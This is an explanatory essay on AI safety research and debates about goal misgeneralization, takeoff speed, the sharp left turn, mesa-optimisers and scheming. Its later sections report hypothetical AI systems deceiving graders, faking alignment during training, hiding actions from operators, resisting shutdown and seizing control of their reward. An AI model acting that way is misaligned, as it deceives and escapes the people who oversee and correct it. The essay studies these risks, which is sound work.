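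Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, but a policy that just cycles through three rightward moves got it 55.5 per cent of the time, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. They also saw the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Two of the five researchers worked for a company that was promoting its own remedy, which raised the success rate to 71.7 per cent, but the failure matches what Langosco and colleagues found.

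Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall where the coin used to be or simply to move right. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. Their training method also uses a critic, a network output that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. Because the critic's estimates were highest at the wall but the agent ran through it, speaking of "the agent's goal" is a simplification even in this small case.

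Running to the right might be a habit rather than a goal, and Langosco and colleagues offered a test to distinguish the two. The test compares how probable the observed moves would be if the policy were pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, with how probable they would be if it were following some fixed rule. In a small grid where they could do the calculation, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its own starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger settings, so the argument that the CoinRun agent had a goal relies on how it behaved.

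Their other experiments are harder to explain as habit. In one maze game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Marklund and colleagues worried about designers who reward a means as if it were an end, but these agents learned to pursue keys even though they were rewarded only for opening chests.

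That also distinguishes these failures from the one in CoastRunners. The boat scored highly on a badly chosen reward, so a better reward would have fixed the problem. This would not have helped the CoinRun agent, which already had a good reward but scored poorly once the situation changed.

Changing the training data did help. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the error. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a second team found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the region around that corner where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

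### Which goal survives a second round of training

In all these experiments the agent trained on one task, whereas modern systems usually go through several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that the last stage did not settle what agents pursued in a set of small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object each, such as a red cross, and another 96 on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more. They then placed two objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first, using 276 different pairs and 100 mazes for each pair.

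Training had not required the agents to rank these objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs, and the scores predicted which object the agent favoured in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Agents also kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.

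Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those feature values until the object reaches a fixed target value. If the target is 1, all features are equally easy to notice, and their values start at 0, training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so a second stage of training on red crosses adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends with 0.75 for red, 0.5 for diamond and 0.25 for cross. It would therefore prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, although crosses were the more recent goal.

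The full model also allows some features to be more noticeable than others. Across 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object present, it predicted the preferred object 88 per cent of the time. A version that used only the last training stage was right 77 per cent of the time. A version that included both stages but not their order was right 87 per cent of the time, so order had a fairly small effect overall. The agents were small networks of a single design in simple mazes, with one training run per agent, and "preference" here means only a tendency to reach one object first. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a final round of training will erase the effects of earlier training.

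Ten months of training gave OpenAI Five nothing it could use outside Dota 2, and another ten would hardly have helped, which is a fair point for sceptics of dangerous agency. XLand is less reassuring, because training on varied tasks did produce agents that adapted to new ones, and developers can add variety. The kind of variety matters too. CoinRun's thousands of levels varied the obstacles, so the agent learned to handle new ones. But the coin was always in the same place, so more levels like these would have made the agent better at running without teaching it to look for coins.

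## 2008 to 2023: whether danger would arrive gradually or in a leap

People were debating how much warning there would be of a dangerous general system before any of these game-playing agents existed. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued about it on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that they debated in person in June 2011 and that MIRI published an ebook of the exchanges in 2013. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI system improving so fast that it gets far ahead of everyone else.

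### One machine or a whole economy

Yudkowsky's case started from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and share most of their DNA, but only humans build aircraft. This suggested to him that a few changes to a mind's design can add a great deal of ability. An AI system that understood its own design could look for such changes itself, and each success would make it better at finding the next. It might also spread to thousands of times more hardware within minutes, whereas human ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

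The argument about self-improvement depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in total before progress stops, whereas an average of 1.1 produces more than 1,100 in fifty rounds. Yudkowsky thought it would be a strange coincidence if the average stayed close enough to 1 for progress to be steady.

Hanson agreed that AI could make the world economy grow much faster, but doubted that the growth would be local. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he describes the local scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in software architecture and its system rapidly pulls ahead. Hanson objected that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which rely on many specialised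 parts, and that no single part would improve performance on all of them. He argued that a small project would have to improve thousands of parts faster than the rest of the world, which is also innovating and selling the results.

Hanson also appealed to history in *Foom Debate, Again*, where he counts only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and lastingly raised growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Many other new factors had no such effect, so he concludes that one more, even the ability of AI systems to redesign themselves, probably wouldn't either. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker that interviewed Hanson, recorded the related point that economic models sometimes contain feedback loops that could run away in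 theory but rarely do in practice.

Three events are very few to generalise from, and Hanson called the resulting forecast weak. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can pick a comparison that gives the answer they want. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies to comparisons with chimpanzees as much as to comparisons with the Industrial Revolution.

### What each side made of AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned Go without any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson, who had expected accumulated knowledge to prevent rapid gains. He argued that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player, and that one laboratory had done it with a simple design, without needing parts from a whole industry.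 Programs had also gone from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in about two years, even without self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that beat humans at a particular job, and that computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another was weak evidence about whether a broad system could be simple. He thought the complexity of the broadest systems people could examine, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

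Language models have since given each side some support. Their basic design is fairly simple and handles many subjects, which counts against Hanson's view that breadth needs many separately developed parts. In his favor, they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge AlphaGo Zero did without. Several rival companies have also built models of similar ability, and none has moved far ahead of the rest of the world.

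### Christiano's case for continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for the gradual side without relying on Hanson's picture of many specialised parts. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) predicts a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing at a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than growth today.

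The argument for gradual change is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. The world should therefore change radically before the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano thought most past technologies fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. If the argument is right, people will have weaker systems to test and some time to react. Christiano still gave fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

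Christiano considered chimpanzees the best argument for the other side. If AI just short of human level were as economically useless as a chimpanzee, there would be no four-year doubling. He replies in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so large gains were available as soon as a few changes happened to help, whereas AI developers will try to make every version useful and will already have taken such gains. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap when it set one up, but only because of a very odd oversight.

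When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing, Yudkowsky answered that why the human leap happened mattered less than the fact that it was possible. Evolution changes only a limited number of genes at a time. If that turned something like a chimpanzee into a human, small changes to some designs must bring very broad gains, and AI researchers might find such a change too. Yudkowsky also denied that an earlier version with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the impact. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but an almost-working reactor was of little use. Regulation could also hide progress, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters if most of the delay is in getting it to people.

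Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about self-improvement for similar reasons. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be only days, since a reactor in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones behaves very differently from one at 1.001. Alexander doubted the comparison because nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons being lost. Alexander also argued that tools that help programmers had already started the loop of self-improvement, so anyone who expects a sudden jump after long, gradual progress needs specific evidence for it. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later defence of the sudden view, tries to shift that burden to those who expect smooth progress. It argues that smooth progress requires a bottleneck that researchers can remove only slowly, and that it is hard to say what that bottleneck would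 be.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that economic output may be a poor measure of AI progress, even if that progress is smooth. Suppose AI initially produces 1 per cent of output, and its output grows tenfold every year while everything else stays the same. Total output goes from 100 to 109, then 199, then 1,099. That is growth of 9 per cent in the first year, 83 per cent in the second and 452 per cent in the third, although AI's output grew at a constant rate.

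Estimates of takeoff speed also depend on the starting point. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it, assuming it got there by 2100. He put the chance of this taking under a year at about 25 per cent, and under three years at about 50 per cent. For AI research and development alone, the chances were about 10 and 30 per cent. AI research would probably be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so an estimate that starts with the wider economy misses part of the process.

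Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected steady trends until shortly before the end. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The result surprised both of them and favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence.

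### Losing control without a leap

Christiano did not think gradual progress would be safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two ways people could lose control over systems spread across a whole economy. Both start from training by trial and error, so they are directly relevant to RL.

In the first scenario, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, while progress on goals that are hard to measure falls behind. A system can learn to persuade someone by trial and error because it soon finds out whether it succeeded. It gets no such clear feedback on whether it helped that person work out what is true. Police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and end up suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would fix the measures for a while, but the fixes would become too complicated to make without AI. There might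 never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In the second, training happens to produce policies that seek influence for its own sake. Such a policy would score well, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. One reason to expect it is that many different goals could lead to influence-seeking. But training changes policies gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is clever enough to gain from pretending. If training did produce influence-seekers, tests of good behaviour would mostly teach them to appear well behaved.

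This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that no single system has to be able to defeat everyone. Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as people could recover from their failures. During a war or a serious cyberattack, a few might stop cooperating, which would worsen the crisis and lead others to do the same. Even if capability rose slowly for years, control could collapse within days. Christiano's position on economic growth therefore doesn't rule out a leap in consequences. Neither story shows that training will produce influence-seekers.

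### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, expected a leap in capability that would also expose a failure of alignment, meaning the match between what a system pursues and what its developers want. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), called this the "sharp left turn". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point a system's abilities will start to work far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It won't need specific training for its most impressive feats.
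2. Different tasks teach many of the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training on them keeps pushing a system towards general ability.
3. Those lessons work for almost any objective, and nothing comparable pushes a system towards the objective its developers intended.
4. When the abilities generalise, the good behaviour that training produced will therefore fail to generalise with them. Instrumental goals such as survival will override it.

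Soares imagines developers who train a system in many video games. The system follows instructions, lets certain characters remove it from a game and gives good answers to moral questions. The developers conclude that alignment was easy. Once the system understands the wider world, it keeps the skills it learned but starts to avoid shutdown.

Human evolution is the main illustration. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and a desire for sex. Their descendants' abilities spread to rocket engineering, which selection had never rewarded, but even when they understood reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They invented contraception and kept enjoying food.

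The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin also kept its skill and lost the intended goal. This partly supports the idea that an agent's skills can carry over to new situations when its goal doesn't, but the agent had no reason to resist correction and understood the world no better than before. *Sharp Left Turn*, a defence of Soares, argues that the theory describes a specific mechanism, not just that capabilities sometimes generalise further than goals. An experiment like CoinRun therefore can't confirm the whole argument.

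It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against a left turn. Soares rules out good performance on moral questions in advance, since a system could understand morality without caring about it. Soares might reconsider given a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain unspecified capability thresholds without a left turn. Soares acknowledges the difficulty but gives developers no clear test to run beforehand. Soares and Yudkowsky repeated the broader warning in a 2025 book.

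### Is evolution a good guide to training?

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence about whether AI will take such a turn. He starts from the fact that brains learn much faster than evolution does. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the species. In most animals, nearly everything a brain learns is lost when the animal dies, but human culture let some of it survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 passed to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

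On this account, humans leapt ahead because culture removed a bottleneck, and this did not require a sudden large improvement in individual brains. Modern AI training has no bottleneck of that size. Developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. Those weights hold what the network has learned, and nobody deletes them after each step. To repeat evolution's leap, a developer would have to build an inner learner, give it about a billion times more learning than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, if only because it would waste so much computing power.

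Pope makes a similar point about contraception. Each person's brain learns its desires from its own experiences, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs than one group of people moved to a new environment. We therefore can't use the comparison to predict how a single trained network will behave when its surroundings change.

Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. But both routes would build on processes that developers can already study. Pope considers self-gathered data riskier, because systems trained on their own outputs could drift away from human values. To see whether alignment would survive rapid advances, Pope compares eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability, predicts that no advance would conflict disastrously with any technique, and recommends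 testing this.

One reader replied to Pope that humans had made at least two leaps. Culture might explain why modern behaviour appeared, but not why abilities jumped again once enough modern humans were living together. If that second leap reflects something general about intelligence, as it might, AI could make it too. Yudkowsky had earlier answered Christiano that, whatever caused the human leap, evolution found a design that copes with a remarkable range of new problems.

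Pope's account weakens evolution as evidence for a sudden jump in AI. It does less to weaken Soares's third premise, that general skill is compatible with almost any objective, because that premise doesn't depend on how humans evolved. How well Pope's distinction holds will also depend on how developers build future systems. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent already had a small inner learner, since it could improve at a task with its weights frozen, but it lost what it had learned when the task ended, much as an animal does when it dies. A system that kept what it learned for months and chose what to learn next would be closer to the human case. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the dispute, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will learn on their own rather than under supervision. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

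### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

Meanwhile, researchers had found apparent leaps in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and co-authors called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The models they compared were trained mostly to predict text, with different amounts of computing power. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted this.

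Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched, and the other only if the model rated the correct option above the rest. When the three researchers instead counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, improvement looked smooth. They also created apparent leaps in image-processing networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

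Tasks with many steps show the same effect. If an agent must get 50 steps right in a row, and each step has the same independent chance of success, its chance of finishing is the chance of success on one step raised to the 50th power.

| Success on each step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 13.0% |
| 0.98 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% |

When the agent's success rate on each step rises by nine percentage points, it goes from almost certain failure to succeeding more often than not. The longest task it can finish half the time grows from about 7 steps to 69. Evaluators tracked this measure closely in 2025 and 2026.

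The jump in the right-hand column is still real, even though the figures in the left-hand column change smoothly. Somebody who hires an agent to do a 50-step job wants the whole job finished, and a system trying to copy itself to other computers likewise fails if any one step fails. Schaeffer and co-authors showed that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model, but they didn't claim that real leaps never happen. Wei and co-authors had already considered harsh scoring as an explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps appeared on simple classification tasks.

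A smooth measure may give warning of danger, but only if evaluators know how it relates to the ability they are worried about. In the discussion Alexander reports, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that models had steadily improved at predicting text, but nobody could tell from this when useful abilities would appear. Yudkowsky added that nobody knows where on such a curve dangerous abilities appear. Christiano replied that gradualists could also make predictions about money earned, jobs done or any other measure their critics chose. For a 50-step task, evaluators can at least measure the steps separately, but they have to do so precisely, because success rates of 0.98 and 0.99 per step look almost the same on a short test and lead to very different results on the whole task.

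The table's assumptions also do not hold for real agents. An agent that noticed and repaired half its mistakes would raise its effective success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.95, and its chance of finishing from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. Performance could therefore rise more steeply than the table shows if agents learn to check their work.

This arithmetic does not address what an agent would try to do, which could also change suddenly. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators. It would behave well to avoid being caught, but an AI that could hide everything might not. If each of 50 forbidden actions had a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance of all 50 going unnoticed would be 7.7 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would be 95 per cent. A smooth improvement in concealment could change behaviour abruptly,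 provided the system has a goal that its operators would object to and weighs the risk of being caught.

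## 2016 to 2024: whether training by reward gives a network goals of its own

Most forecasts of a sudden loss of control assumed that an advanced system would have goals. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers argued about whether training would give it any. Part of that argument was about whether developers need to build agents at all.

### Tools and agents

One popular safety proposal was to build only tools, which make predictions and recommendations, and leave every action to people. In a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools. An agent that runs a data centre doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. Agents should also learn better, because the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

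Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued the other side in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler described a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops. A company that wanted a new drug might use one service to propose molecules and another to predict their side effects, with people choosing between the results. Drexler thought such services could together do whatever a general agent could, including developing better services. AI could then speed up AI research without any single system improving itself.

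Drexler and Branwen could both be right, since Drexler's case is about what is possible and Branwen's is about what developers will choose. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra notes that Drexler's services would divide planning among many models, each able to plan well only in a narrow domain. Cotra thought it most straightforward to train one model on everything. Developers have mostly done that, although each training episode is still a bounded task, as Drexler wanted.

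### Optimisers inside the network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and co-authors raised the possibility that a developer who wants a tool might get something else. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well, and they asked what would happen if the resulting network also worked by searching. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser. It searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the network.

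Suppose two networks can both get through a set of mazes. One has stored a rule, such as "turn left at red walls". The other builds a map, considers several routes and picks the one that ends nearest the exit. Only the second is an inner optimiser. Training on more varied mazes favours the second network, because a search can handle layouts that no stored rule covers. Its objective may differ from the reward. If every exit in training had a green door, it might search for green doors. Nobody showed that the CoinRun agent searched for anything, so it is not a confirmed example of an inner optimiser.

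Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that an inner objective would reveal much about a system's behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many plans and a second network to estimate each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system has an explicit objective and searches for ways to meet it. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that the second network wrongly rates as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the second network learned only which features of past plans were associated with lawsuits.

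This is a good reason not to assume that a system will behave coherently just because it runs a search. It applies less well to a system that accurately predicts the consequences of its plans and scores those consequences. Such a system would predict that a plan to blackmail the managers might work.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains one model, Alex, to do any research job a scientist could do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and images and to imitate people's actions. Magma then applies RL on tasks that range from maths puzzles and games to software and business advice, with both people and programs as graders. Cotra assumes that this method can produce a system capable of frontier science, that Magma keeps going until it has one, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. The argument has five steps:

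1. Memorised answers and crude rules can't cope with so many hard tasks, so Alex acquires a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make creative plans.
2. That understanding extends to Alex's own position. Alex can work out that it is a model in training, and what its graders believe, notice and like. Cotra calls this situational awareness.
3. Graders make mistakes. If a grader holds a false belief, an answer that agrees with it earns more reward than a true one.
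4. Playing to the grader therefore earns more than consistent honesty, so training favours it.
5. After release, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow. Eventually, seizing control of the reward would earn more than continuing to please people.

Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if the three assumptions hold, but doesn't claim that Magma's recklessness is realistic. She assumes it to find out what would happen without better precautions.

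To illustrate the fourth step, suppose graders misjudge 10 tasks in 1,000. A model that is always honest earns 990 points, while one that tells graders what they want to hear on those 10 tasks earns 1,000. Better graders might cut the mistakes to one, but even perfect graders would only produce a tie. Magma can also set traps and penalise the lies it catches, but Cotra expects this to remove only the bad behaviour that people can detect. Penalising a failed attempt to seize power might teach Alex to wait for a better chance.

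The advantage in this example is 1 per cent, and it assumes that thinking about the grader doesn't hurt Alex's performance on the tasks. If the extra reasoning made Alex fail 11 more tasks, honesty would score higher. Training might also settle on honesty because it is a simpler strategy. Cotra thinks relying on this is dangerous, since the same training process would have to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but miss a strategy that reliably scores higher.

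The last step doesn't require Alex to want reward. If training gave Alex other motives, Cotra thinks they would probably also be better served without people in control. Alex could in principle want to help people, but it would still have had to do what its graders would rate highly to earn the most reward. Training would therefore not have particularly favoured this goal over many others. Alex would seize control by applying the right lesson very well, whereas the CoinRun agent failed because it had learned the wrong one, so a larger model that generalised better would make Alex's problem worse.

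### Three routes to a wrong goal

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) wanted to connect such arguments more closely to research on neural networks. They assume that a developer trains a large model to predict data and then applies RL from human feedback, in which a learned model of people's judgements supplies the reward.

Ngo and colleagues define a network as planning towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence, predicts which plans would lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses those predictions to choose plans that lead to certain favoured outcomes. The network doesn't need a separate search module. They treat it as an open question how far existing networks fit this definition. Some evidence suggests that networks can represent such outcomes. An agent that played Capture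 the Flag had a neuron that became active when the other team took its flag, and AlphaZero's network learned human chess concepts such as king safety.

They then describe three ways in which training could reinforce a goal that people don't want:

- Graders may make the same mistake across many tasks. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated claw learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it looked as if it had grasped the ball. Repeated over many tasks, such rewards could teach the goal of convincing people.
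- The network may come to pursue the feedback itself, for example the number that a supervisor records. This could happen even if the graders made no mistakes.
- Something else may regularly accompany reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training might reinforce the acquisition of resources for its own sake.

Any one of these routes would be enough, so the argument would hold even if reward never became a network's goal. Ngo and colleagues' argument also requires the goal to be broad, meaning that it applies in many kinds of situation. Their best example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions mostly in English and then also followed them in French. This shows that behavior learned in a narrow setting can spread widely, though the behavior in this case was obedience, which the developers wanted.

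A network with a broad, unwanted goal and enough situational awareness could then make Bostrom's treacherous turn, behaving well during training and pursuing its own goal afterwards. Ngo and colleagues compare two policies with the same unwanted goal. The short-sighted one acts on the goal immediately, scores badly and gets corrected, while the far-sighted one gives the rewarded answers until training ends and so keeps its goal. They call the far-sighted policy's behaviour deceptive alignment. It is a form of scheming, which means behaving well in training or testing to pursue a different goal later.

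Ngo and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 85 per cent of questions about its own design and training correctly, and made no errors when asked which news articles could have been in its training data. They present this as evidence that models were acquiring the necessary awareness. The results show what a model can tell about its situation, but are not evidence that it wants to exploit that situation. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that many of their concepts remain informal.

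### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) distinguishes reward from a network's goal. It calls a system a reward optimiser only if the system reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, it could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has strengthened plans to do so. A robot that has come to care about tidying up even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about buttons.

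Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as for reward itself, in answer to the objection that it selects for whatever gets the most reward. If a robot earns reward only when rubbish reaches the bin, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin will do as well as one that wants reward. Like Soares, Turner points out that humans didn't evolve the goal of leaving descendants. Some theorems guarantee that RL will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require conditions that real training can't meet, such as trying every possible action at least once, which would soon destroy the agent.

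Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, like the two-action example in the first section. A critic argued that AlphaZero as a complete system does aim at its reward, because its search will give up pieces if that makes a win more likely. Turner replied that the search relies on estimates from a network trained by reward, and that these may track something correlated with winning rather than winning itself. The critic answered that more search corrects the estimates, so this difference shrinks as the system gets stronger.

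Turner had argued that an agent would learn to care about rubbish long before it knew what reward was. But a language model has read about reward before RL begins, so training could strengthen any reasoning about reward that it already does. Turner has given up that part of the argument and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously.

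The essay also mentions the complication that training on mazes or sonnets strengthens the skill for that task, but both could strengthen thinking about reward. This matters more as developers add environments, because variety might favour the one motive that helps in all of them, an idea later developed in the behavioural selection model.

Even if Turner is right, the trained network may not be safe. Quintin Pope wrote in a note to the essay that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. Turner argues that reward is an unlikely goal, but the mechanism he describes is much the same as the one behind Ngo and colleagues' third route, in which training reinforces something that accompanies reward.

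### Counting possible goals

Cotra's point that helping people is only one possible goal among many is a counting argument. Joe Carlsmith examined such arguments at length in a 2023 report on scheming. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well would help it gain power later. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, that there are so many ways to end up with a schemer that the possibility deserves serious weight.

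Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though nearly all the functions that fit those examples fail on other pairs. With 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, the number of such functions is astronomical. Training can also produce bad solutions of this kind. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training found a nearby network that scored 98.5 per cent.

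Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the process. According to the essay, counting arguments still provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train systems.

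Defenders reply that a sensible count gives simpler possibilities more weight, much as AIXI does with programs. This explains why networks learn to add, since addition is simpler than a table of arbitrary answers, but it doesn't settle what goals they will have. Suppose one helpful goal takes 10 bits to describe, 1,000 unwanted goals take 20 bits each, and each extra bit halves a goal's weight. The unwanted goals together are then about as likely as the helpful one. If they take only 15 bits each, they are together about 31 times as likely. Nobody knows the right numbers for a real network, or whether bits are the right measure.

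A second reply is that the comparison with addition is flawed because success on tests can't rule out scheming. A network that has only memorised its examples will get new sums wrong when tested, but a capable schemer would get them right whatever its goal. This reply applies only if the system already understands its training and plans around it. The commenter who made it accepted that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence if such scheming were unlikely for other reasons.

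Carlsmith gave several reasons why training might not produce a schemer. A schemer has to work out why scoring well serves its goal and keep checking whether it is time to act, and this effort could lower its score. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises any long-term goal that lowers its reward. Scheming may also fail to protect the goal. Carlsmith imagines somebody who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts their brain to make them stack better, and who might end up caring about bricks. Having a simpler goal would also free up little of a network's capacity. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes up a millionth of the network.

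However, training might produce a long-term goal by chance, and the model might start to scheme once it understood its situation well enough. Turning a model into a schemer could also be the easiest way for training to raise the model's score. Carlsmith thought long-term goals were more likely in models trained on long tasks, which matters for developers who want agents to work for days. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a system that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals, understands its situation and has gone through ordinary training on long, varied, real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope suggested 0.1 per cent or less for scheming that emerges spontaneously in future systems.

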